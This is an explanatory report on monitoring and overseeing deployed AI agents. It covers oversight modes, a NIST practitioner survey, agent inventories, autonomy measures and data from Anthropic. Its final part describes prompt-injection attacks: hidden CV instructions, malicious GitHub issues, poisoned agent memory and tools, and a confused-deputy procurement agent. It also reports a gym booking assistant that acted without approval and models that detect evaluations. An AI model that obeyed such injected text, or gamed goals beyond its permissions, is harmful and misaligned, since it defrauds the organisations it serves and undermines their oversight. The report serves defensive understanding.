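# Monitoring deployed AI systems: human oversight, security review and the search for exploitable vulnerabilities

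## What does it mean to monitor and oversee an AI system in use?

Monitoring an AI system means measuring and recording what it does once it is in use. Human oversight means supervision by people who can understand, stop, correct or reverse what it does. Software companies monitored their products in use well before language models, and researchers have studied for decades how operators supervise automation in aircraft and nuclear plants. Organisations now need both practices for AI because they run AI systems that read outside material, hold credentials and change records in other software, often with nobody watching each step.

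### From text to action

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or pay an invoice. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and surrounding software, and one model can be part of several systems (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026, *Operationalizing AI Guidance*). A retailer might use the same model in one system that answers questions about opening hours and in another that issues refunds. Testing the model alone would not cover the refund limit, the account refunds are paid from or the customer records the system can access.

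An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with limited human intervention, though people still design and configure it. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. Some agents can also start sub-agents for parts of a job, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

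An AI model turns text into action through tool calls. The developer first gives the model a written description of what each available tool does and what details it needs. When asked to pay an invoice, the model writes a short structured request that names the payment tool, the payee and the amount. The surrounding software recognises this text as a request, applies any checks the developer has built in, and passes it to the payment program using an account's credentials. If that account has permission to pay, the program makes the payment. The software then adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the model either writes another request or stops.

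The payment program in this example checks the account but has no access to the reasoning behind the request. Privilege, meaning what an account or credential allows a system to read, change or execute, therefore limits the damage a bad request can do. This is the argument for least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs. The text returned to the model is also a risk, because an outsider who can write into material the model reads may be able to plant instructions there, an attack known as prompt injection.

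An AI system's tools affect how much there is to monitor. After a workshop with about 140 experts, NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* classified tools by whether they only read or can also write, and by whether they work in a trusted or an untrusted environment. A system that looks up passages in a company's own documents is among the least exposed. A research agent that reads the open web cannot change anything, but strangers wrote much of what it reads. An agent that operates a whole computer in an untrusted environment can both make changes and encounter untrusted content, so it requires the most monitoring.

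### Vulnerability, flaw, misuse and incident

People who work on these systems use four words for things going wrong, and the words often overlap in practice.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to cause harm or gain access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer support agent that checks permissions once, at start-up, and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over a connected scheduling component can use the outdated permission to reach account functions that should require a new check each time.

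A flaw is broader than a vulnerability and needs no attacker. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition that covers any condition in a system leading to undesirable effects or policy violations. For example, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they force a restart, which would meet its target but leave the server less safe.

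Misuse occurs when a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. This is misuse by the insider, but the scenario also contains a vulnerability, because the agent didn't need permission to delete logs and it accepted the order from someone outside the privileged IT group.

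An incident is an event in which harm, unauthorised access or unauthorised action has occurred. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a press report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The directorate treated the case as specification gaming, its term for reaching a stated goal in a way the user did not intend.

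Rao and colleagues cite work that describes "AI incident" as a relatively new term without a clear definition, and they note that each public incident database applies its own criteria. Counts from different databases are therefore hard to compare.

### Three forms of human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to change it, because without control they can do little but report the damage.

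The joint guidance recommends human control before, during and after an agent's actions. Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", an agent might prepare a payment, which the software holds until a person approves it. Under supervision with intervention, or "human on the loop", a person watches the agent make the payment and can halt it. In review after the fact, a person later reads the record and reverses the payment if that is still possible.

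Of these, only prior approval can stop the first bad payment every time, provided the approver notices it, but it requires a person's attention for every action. Live supervision takes less attention per action, but the supervisor has to keep up, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Later review covers the most work. Its value depends on the designer having already provided a record good enough to reconstruct what happened and actions that somebody can undo, a remedy the gym assistant's user did not have.

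Most organisations will need a mixture, and the agencies say designers and operators, not the agent, should decide which kind of oversight each action gets. They suggest sorting actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility, and requiring prior approval for actions such as system resets, sending traffic outside the network and deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has looked at them, because deleted logs can't be reviewed later.

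Gaube and colleagues instead divide the work by who does it and over what period. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects a single AI-written report, a system designer watches many results for gradual decline and retrains the model, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. A radiologist reviewing one scan at a time would not notice the decline, and a designer working from aggregate results would act too late to help the individual patient.

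### Why tests before release are not enough

Even after thorough testing, a developer may not know how a system will behave in use, partly because the same input can produce different behaviour. Rao and colleagues call AI outputs "typically non-deterministic", and the six agencies attribute the variation in agents' behaviour to randomness in the model's output, differences in the text in the model's context, and changes in the agent's environment.

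Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one run out of 1,000, and each run is independent. A tester who runs it 500 times has a 61 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 500) of seeing nothing wrong. An organisation that then runs the agent 20,000 times a month should expect about twenty harmful actions a month. The tester would need about 3,000 runs of a single task in a single setting to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

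The second difficulty is the setting in which systems are tested. The agencies find that current methods of evaluating agents are sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly capture real conditions. Rao and colleagues add that researchers have found some models detecting that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that such models behave differently in tests than in use.

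The system also changes after release. Users make requests that nobody anticipated, vendors ship new versions and features, and tools load new software packages while running. Permissions can become unsafe even if nobody changes them. In the agencies' longest scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output, which that review could not have taken into account. When an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, the attacker gains all of the agent's access, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted account performed every action.

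Testing before release is still useful because it finds the frequent faults with little effort, before they harm anyone, and provides a baseline for later measurements.

### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest survey of the field is by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. Its eight authors worked at NIST, all but one in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its AI testing unit. They define monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, of a system that is at least partly in operation, and they exclude studies of AI adoption or the wider economy.

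They drafted a set of categories from 23 papers and took it to practitioners in three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies with 33 attendees, one for outside experts with 26, and one for the NIST AI Consortium with 157. (These figures add up to 216, although the participant count in the method description is more than 250.) The reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and excerpts from the papers were added to the same classification. The result was six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties.

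| Category | Question it answers | Difficulties that practitioners or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Few datasets with known right answers; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines and services |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research on how people and systems affect each other over time |
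| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently when it is under observation |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and directives? | Many organisations do not look for breaches of terms of service; rules vary by place |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; incident records miss harm spread thinly over many people |

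Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop attendees' remarks than of the papers, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors. The difference may also reflect who attended the workshop and which papers the team collected.

Some problems affect all six categories, starting with the absence of standards. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee remarked. Others did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. A common standard is hard to write because the right measure depends on the use. A system that drafts advertising copy and one that triages patients can run on the same model but need different alerts.

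Fragmented logs create a more practical problem. An agent's single task may pass through a model provider, a cloud service and several outside tools, each of which keeps its own log or none. To find out why a payment went out, someone has to piece these logs together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that tools may also operate outside what the organisation monitors, and that the logs that do exist are often huge, repetitive and loosely structured.

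Organisations also learn little from one another's failures. Attendees saw few incentives to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Some did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security vulnerability. One complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which would miss incidents that journalists never hear about. Activity logs may also hold personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent.

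The remaining shared problem is scale. Human review becomes more expensive as users and actions increase, qualified staff are scarce, and one paper in the review expresses doubt that people can keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. Attendees asked how to combine human judgement with a second model that grades the first one's output. They did not agree on an answer, or on who should monitor and how often.

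NIST AI 800-4 reports the views of practitioners and researchers. It does not test any monitoring method, and it presents the documentation of problems as its main contribution. The workshops were not recorded, so the quotations come from notes and are only near-verbatim. At the largest session, about 84 of the 157 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 said they deployed or distributed systems (people could choose more than one role). The survey is good evidence that certain difficulties are widely felt, but an organisation cannot use it to work out how many incidents a missing log conceals or whether a given tool would have caught them.

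### The working cycle

The practices form a cycle. An organisation lists what each system can do, records what the system does, has people judge the doubtful cases, tests for weaknesses, fixes those it finds, and tests again. Crichton and colleagues describe a longer cycle that runs from planning through testing, deployment, monitoring, response and improvement, then returns to a new self-assessment. They note that some stages, including monitoring, are continuous.

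The procurement agent shows why the order matters. The list comes first because nobody can tell whether the log is complete without a record of the agent's accounts, tools and permissions, and of the other agents that rely on it. The log then supplies the doubtful cases, such as a contract changed at an odd hour or a payment to a new supplier, and a person who knows the business decides whether each one was legitimate. Testers use these decisions to choose where to look. If a reviewer finds that one tool's output led to a strange payment, the testers can check, with permission and without risking real money, whether an attacker could produce the same result.

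Suppose the testers find that an attack is possible, and the organisation narrows the agent's access. The change may block the attack, but it may also stop ordinary payments or leave the same contracts reachable through another agent that still trusts this one. The testers therefore repeat the attack enough times to allow for variation between runs, and run the agent's normal work alongside it. The new permissions are added to the list.

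## How can an organisation tell how much its AI systems control?

An organisation can get three different answers when it asks how much its AI systems control. A developer may describe what the model can do, such as write and release a software update without help. A system administrator may list what the agent's accounts allow, and an operations manager may count the actions the agent took last week without a human decision. A system can rank high on any one of these measures and low on the others. For example, a modest model with an administrator's credential can delete records that a far more capable model without the credential cannot, and an agent with wide access may do little on its own because staff approve every step.

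Testers measure a system's capability by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI automates in practice. A single score also hides differences between jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for agents working alone on the company's own research: 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models. To learn what a system can do in its accounts department, an organisation should test it on accounts work.

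To know what its AI systems are permitted to do and what they do unattended, an organisation needs an inventory of its agents and their owners, a map of the credentials the agents hold and the systems they can reach, and a log of the agents' actions. Capability tests do not provide this information.

### An inventory of agents and owners

An inventory needs an entry for each AI system rather than each model, because several systems may share one model. A useful entry lists the system's purpose, model version, tools and accounts, the agents it can start, the agents that rely on its output, and the actions that need approval. It also names an owner who can judge whether an odd action was legitimate and switch the system off. Owners change jobs, so the entry needs a deputy and a review date.

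The model's supplier cannot draw up this list for its customers. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that it has only a limited view of how customers build their agents. It cannot reliably group separate requests from a customer's software into one session, or see whether anyone at the customer's organisation reviews the result.

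Some AI systems come into use without anyone registering them. If an employee connects an AI assistant to a work mailbox using their own login, the mail server records the assistant's messages as the employee's. Investigators can look for such use in the list of outside applications that staff have allowed into company accounts, in expense claims, in network traffic to model providers and in access keys left in program code. An employee who copies a contract into a chatbot on a private phone leaves none of these traces. The organisation will probably find some of the remaining use by asking staff what they use, without penalising them for answering.

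An agent may start dozens of sub-agents for a single job and close them minutes later, so a registry that listed each one would always be out of date. It is more practical to register the parent agent along with rules for its sub-agents: what kinds it may start, how many at once, which of its privileges they receive and when those privileges expire. Each sub-agent then gets its own identifier, which the log stores beside the parent's. If the sub-agents all share the parent's account, an investigator sees one account doing fifty things at once and can't tell which instruction led to which action. Anthropic cites a paper by Chan and colleagues (2024) that assesses agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring as ways to make agents more visible.

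Staff can check the registry by comparing it with the agents they observe running. If a running agent isn't registered, they should assign it an owner or stop it. A registered agent that shows no activity may be retired but still have working credentials, or it may be running somewhere the search didn't cover. If an agent is both registered and running, its accounts, tools and model version should match its entry. A quarterly comparison will miss an agent that existed for only a fortnight between checks, so organisations whose staff can create agents freely should automate the comparison and run it often.

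An organisation can also use two independent searches to estimate roughly how many agents it has not found. Suppose a search of account permissions finds 60 agents, a search of network traffic finds 40, and 30 of them appear in both. The traffic search found half of the agents that the account search found. If it also found half of all agents, there are about 80 in total (60 × 40 ÷ 30). The two searches together found 70, so about 10 remain unknown. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same agents, which is likely for agents on private devices.

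Surveys have the same problem. A manager who reports that the firm can see its agents' permissions can only speak for the agents they know about. Anthropic cites a survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues (2025), which found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. An assistant that someone connected without telling their colleagues is unlikely to appear in such a survey.

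### A map of credentials and reachable systems

To map what its AI agents control, an organisation starts with the credentials each agent holds. An administrator lists each account's privileges, including any that come from group membership, and then looks for indirect access. An agent may be able to reach further systems by reading a stored password, starting a second agent with wider access or changing its own permissions. The administrator keeps searching until no new access turns up.

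Suppose a deployment agent, which installs new versions of a company's software, has no tool for making payments, but its account can read the company's configuration files, and one of them contains the access key for the payment program. Payments therefore belong on the map of what the agent controls.

Limits on amount and frequency belong there too. An account limited to £500 per payment can still pay out £25,000 a day if it can make 50 such payments.

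Comparing the map with several months of logs shows which permissions the agent has not used. Many of these can be removed, although some are needed for rare events such as restoring a backup. Excess access is also a weakness that attackers exploit. The map goes out of date whenever someone grants new access, and agents sometimes request it themselves. In Anthropic's study, requests for missing credentials, tokens or access accounted for 12 per cent of the times its coding agent stopped of its own accord. If an employee grants one of these requests in the middle of a task, the new permission should be recorded the same day.

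### Four measures to take from the logs

Once the log records each action, the agent that took it, the target and any approval, an organisation can calculate how much happens without a person deciding.

The share of actions taken without prior approval is the number of unapproved actions divided by the total number of actions. An action counts as approved only if that particular action was approved beforehand. Some products have an auto-approval setting that lets the agent proceed with everything, and actions taken under it count as unapproved.

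To measure the share of actions that cannot be reversed, an action can sensibly be counted as reversible if the organisation can restore the earlier state, at a reasonable cost, before anyone suffers harm. Overwriting a file is reversible if a backup exists, but sending an email to a customer is not. Some actions become irreversible with time, such as a bank transfer once it has cleared. It is best to classify each type of action in advance, since an agent's owner may be tempted to call an action reversible after something has gone wrong.

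Interventions per session are the number of times a person stops, corrects or redirects the agent during one continuous piece of work. A fall can mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped checking its work, so this number needs to be read alongside a measure of results. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the coding agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

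The reasons for intervening also matter, because only some interruptions indicate whether the agent was heading for a harmful action. When Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 user interruptions by reason, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came from people who already had enough help to continue alone.

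The length of unattended work is the time between one human input and the next. Organisations should report the longest periods as well as the median, because the riskiest work may happen during them. Elapsed time understates how much an agent does when it uses sub-agents. Ten sub-agents working in parallel for six minutes do an hour's work.

All of these measures depend on what counts as one action. If every tool call counts, an agent that edits a file 50 times appears to control more than one that sends a single large payment. Counting read-only actions separately from those that change something reduces the distortion, but a total across different agents can still mislead.

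### Three agents in one week

A hypothetical company has three agents that together take 10,000 actions a week. The drafting agent, which writes and edits internal documents, takes 8,000 actions. None are irreversible, and 95 per cent are taken without approval. The deployment agent takes 1,800 actions, 70 per cent of them without approval, and 5 per cent of those unapproved actions are irreversible. The payment agent takes 200 actions. All are irreversible, and 40 per cent are taken without approval.

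| Agent | Actions per week | Unapproved | Unapproved and irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 8,000 | 7,600 | 0 |
| Deployment | 1,800 | 1,260 | 63 |
| Payment | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,940 | 143 |

About 89 per cent of actions are unapproved, but 85 per cent of those are the drafting agent's, and someone can undo them. The company should worry most about the 143 unapproved actions that nobody can reverse. The payment agent takes 80 of these, although it accounts for only 2 per cent of all actions. If one unapproved action in 100 is a mistake, the company makes about 89 mistakes a week, of which one or two are permanent.

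A manager trying to reduce the headline figure would probably start with the drafting agent. Requiring approval for every draft would cut the unapproved share from 89 to 13 per cent, but it would add 7,600 decisions a week and leave the 143 without approval. Requiring approval for the 143 instead would add about 29 decisions per working day and lower the unapproved share only to 88 per cent. The second option is the better use of people's time, particularly because reviewers who face thousands of requests tend to stop reading them.

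This plan depends on the software recognising an irreversible deployment before it runs. Otherwise, staff would have to review all 1,260 of the deployment agent's unapproved actions to catch the 63 irreversible ones. The count also includes a £5 refund and a £50,000 transfer on equal terms, so the company should record amounts. It excludes the 120 payments that people approved, which are equally permanent if the approver was wrong.

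Finally, the table covers only agents that the company knows about. Suppose the sales team runs an unregistered agent that sends 150 emails a week to customers without approval. The true share of unapproved actions would still be just under 90 per cent, so nobody watching that figure would notice the agent, but the number of unapproved, irreversible actions would have more than doubled, from 143 to 293.

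### How much autonomy people give Claude

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, applies measures like these to real use, drawing on two sets of data. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which customers' own software uses Claude. This sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine each call only in isolation. The second comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the transcripts themselves, so they had Claude classify them and checked its classifications against internal data where possible.

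Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works unattended by timing each "turn", which lasts from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn is about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and has since declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline may be due to a doubling of the user base and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined office work.

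The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. It also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, based partly on a comparison with an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the comparison gives its conclusion little support, because METR's figure describes how long a task would take a person. A model that finished a five-hour task in a single 40-minute turn would be working at the limit of its measured ability.

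By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but the user can switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

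This is plausible, but the data have other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however they are supervised. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have been more trusting from the start. An interruption rate also doesn't show whether users stepped in before or after any damage.

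An organisation's unapproved share may therefore rise as staff gain experience, even if its policy doesn't change. Staff may gain that experience quickly. A later Anthropic report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 puts average use at 20 hours a week.

In the API sample, 80 per cent of tool calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. Claude detected some human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

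The irreversible share is small, but it amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. About 270,000 calls showed no human involvement. The number of calls in both groups cannot be worked out from the headline shares, and could be anything from none to all 8,000. In the invented company, this overlap mattered most.

The study is also limited because Anthropic sees only its own customers, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. Code is relatively easy to test before release, so people may be slower to trust agents in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to agents that work in many small steps. Anthropic also can't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, and it believes that many of the riskiest actions it found were security tests. The study gives a good account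 of how programmers supervise one product, but it is a much weaker guide to agents that handle money or medical records.

### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have proposed scales that rate an agent's autonomy as a level or a score. The scales measure different things, so an agent can score high on one and low on another.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), whose work Anthropic's study cites, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score an agent's orchestration code, the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools, for attributes of impact and oversight. They demonstrate the method on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for creating agents. The paper presents the method as cheaper and safer than observing an agent at work, because it doesn't require running the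 agent. An organisation could use it before deployment, but code alone doesn't show, for example, whether a person who is supposed to approve payments reads the requests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, rates how people and AI divide the work on a task, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. Anthropic's February study gave individual tool calls separate scores from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe each agent by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality rather than assigning it a single level.

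| Scale | What it rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user's role | One of five levels |
| Stein and colleagues | Impact and oversight, as found in the code | A level of autonomy |
| Epoch AI | How people and AI divide a task | AL0 to AL5 |
| Anthropic | Independence and risk of a tool call | Two scores from 1 to 10 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four properties of the agent | A profile |

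The invented payment agent has two levels of autonomy, depending on the payment, because a person approves 60 per cent of its payments and at most watches the rest. Morris and colleagues (2024) treat autonomy as a choice that people make when they deploy a system, separate from how capable the model is. The payment agent fits this view because its owner could change its autonomy by altering the approval rule.

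High autonomy doesn't always mean high risk, either. In Anthropic's sample, sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. An organisation that sorted its agents by autonomy alone would look at the reminders first, despite their lower risk score. These scores are Claude's own estimates, and Anthropic recommends them only for comparing actions with one another. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because risk increases with autonomy. That may hold for one agent as its owner removes controls, but it doesn't hold well when comparing agents that do different work.

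### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research and development. It published the result, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on how it oversees agents and divides its computing power.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the levels that matter most for the result. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an AL5 system would find a problem, then devise, build, test and deploy a solution with no person involved.

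Claude "led" (AL4) less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, so more than 64 per cent must have been at AL3. Most of the work was therefore still done under close human direction.

The method can produce errors. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate the work. A model may misjudge how much its users contributed, particularly if they planned the work in unrecorded conversations. Staff may also have described Claude's part more fully as they used it more. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard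 method. Modest rating errors would not explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, but the method could easily produce a difference of a few points between two months.

Even an accurate index would not show how much Claude controls. It describes who does the work, and "leads" covers tasks where a person approves every consequential step as well as tasks where the person reads a summary at the end. Some of the oversight figures come closer to measuring control. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj also reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions from that month, and that its system for reviewing completed work escalated about 50 cases a week to people. So people examined very few decisions through that channel. The figures don't include the share of decisions that could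 not be reversed, and the count of agents covers only one platform.

Companies are difficult to compare for the same reasons. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate when working alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. These are success rates, whereas Anthropic's 26 per cent is a share of its research work, so the figures don't show which company has handed more work to its agents.

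Outside evaluators could resolve some of this, and Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to its internal risk teams' so that they can monitor these measures. Much depends on what the evaluators may publish. In an early attempt, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw confidential evidence of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even evaluators with full access might disagree about what it meant.

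## Where do the exploitable weaknesses lie?

An attacker can misuse an agent's access only by interfering somewhere between the text the agent reads and the change it makes. Suppose a company's agent reads suppliers' emails, checks each invoice against the contract and pays the supplier.

### One payment, from email to log

The first weak point is incoming email, because anyone can send it. A fraudster's invoice reaches the same model as a real supplier's, and it may contain instructions written for the agent. Web pages, shared documents and tool results can contain such instructions too.

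The model then decides what to do, and it can get this wrong even without an attacker, for example by treating a credit note as a bill. The payment program cannot distinguish a sound decision from a mistake or a stranger's instruction.

Many agents also keep notes between tasks. If the fraudster's email leads the agent to save a note that a supplier has changed its bank account, the note can misdirect payments weeks later, when the model no longer sees the email and deleting it would not help.

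Tools bring in other people's code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers may publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A tool's results also go back to the model, so a compromised currency converter could return an instruction along with the exchange rate.

A manipulated request passes the credential check if the agent's account is allowed to pay anyone any amount. An attacker who steals the credential doesn't need to manipulate the agent, and the agencies say that theft is easier when organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods or share them between agents.

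Other agents can spread the damage. One might add the fraudster to the list of approved suppliers because the payment agent has already paid the invoice. If agents do not verify who sent a message, an attacker can also forge or alter messages between them.

The last weakness is in the log. An entry that lists only the account, payee and amount shows an authorised agent making a permitted payment, but an investigator would also need to know which email the model had read just before. If the agent can write to the log, an attacker may be able to delete the entry, so the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs.

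### Why prompt injection works

Prompt injection is possible because software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the supplier's email and the latest tool result into one sequence of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. A developer can label the email as outside material, but the label is more text in the same sequence. It reduces the chance that the model will follow instructions in the email but does not eliminate that chance.

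In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. A website might take a name from a search box and insert it into a command in SQL, the language that many databases use. If the programmer pastes the name straight into the command, a visitor can type a command of their own and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately, so that the database always treats the name as data. Language models have no equivalent, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

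In direct injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to disregard its refund limit. The organisation at least knows which account sent the message. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and hides instructions in something the system will read later. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve them for interview. The recruiter would see an ordinary CV and a favourable score.

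Indirect injection is the greater problem for agents, because their work is largely reading what other people have written. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes attacks that start from a single malicious issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site where outsiders can file bug reports on public projects. Researchers showed that such an issue could let an attacker steal credentials or run code in automated workflows built on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations.

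Checking the input helps only partly. An ordinary program can reject a badly formatted date, but email has no fixed format, and instructions are a normal part of business mail. A real supplier and a thief may use the same words to request payment into a new account by Friday. To separate the two requests, a filter would have to verify who sent the message and whether it was true.

Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still, since attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. A trained classifier does better but makes mistakes. If a filter catches 99 attempts out of 100 and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past it. A filter is still worth having, because an email that gets through must also influence the model and reach a useful tool, and because forcing the attacker to make more attempts gives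 the organisation more chances to notice.

Researchers disagree about how much labelling outside text can achieve. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, argue that strictly separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt could have blocked the attack they study. They suggest, among other methods, tagging outside text and instructing the model never to obey it. David C accepts that marking outside text makes attacks harder, but he sees it as trying to impose a distinction that the technology lacks.

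Unless labels are fully reliable, something other than the model has to prevent fraudulent payments while the payment agent reads strangers' mail. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the material it is processing. A stranger who emails the company cannot make payments, so the agent could not make them either while reading the email. It could pass the invoice details to a conventional program that pays only against an approved order. This would make the agent somewhat less convenient, and a false invoice that matched a real order would still be paid.

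### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sorted the security risks of agents into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The procurement agent described earlier is their example of a privilege risk.

The minor tool that the attacker compromises in that scenario may have no payment rights of its own, but the agent does, and the attacker gets it to use them by sending carefully crafted requests. The agent requests a payment and changes a contract. Neither action triggers an alert, because the financial system finds a valid credential with sufficient permission and the other agents accept the new terms.

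Security specialists call the agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that an attacker manipulates into using its privileges to do something the attacker could not do directly. Each system here performed its usual check correctly. The financial system checked whether the agent was allowed to pay, but none of the systems checked on whose behalf it was paying.

In conventional software, programmers can often fix a confused deputy by passing on the identity of the original requester and checking that person's rights as well. This is harder with a language model, because its request results from all the text in its context, so programmers can't identify a single requester from the output. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to limit the damage, since they cannot remove the risk. He adds that a language model may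 be the wrong tool for a task if the remaining risk is too great.

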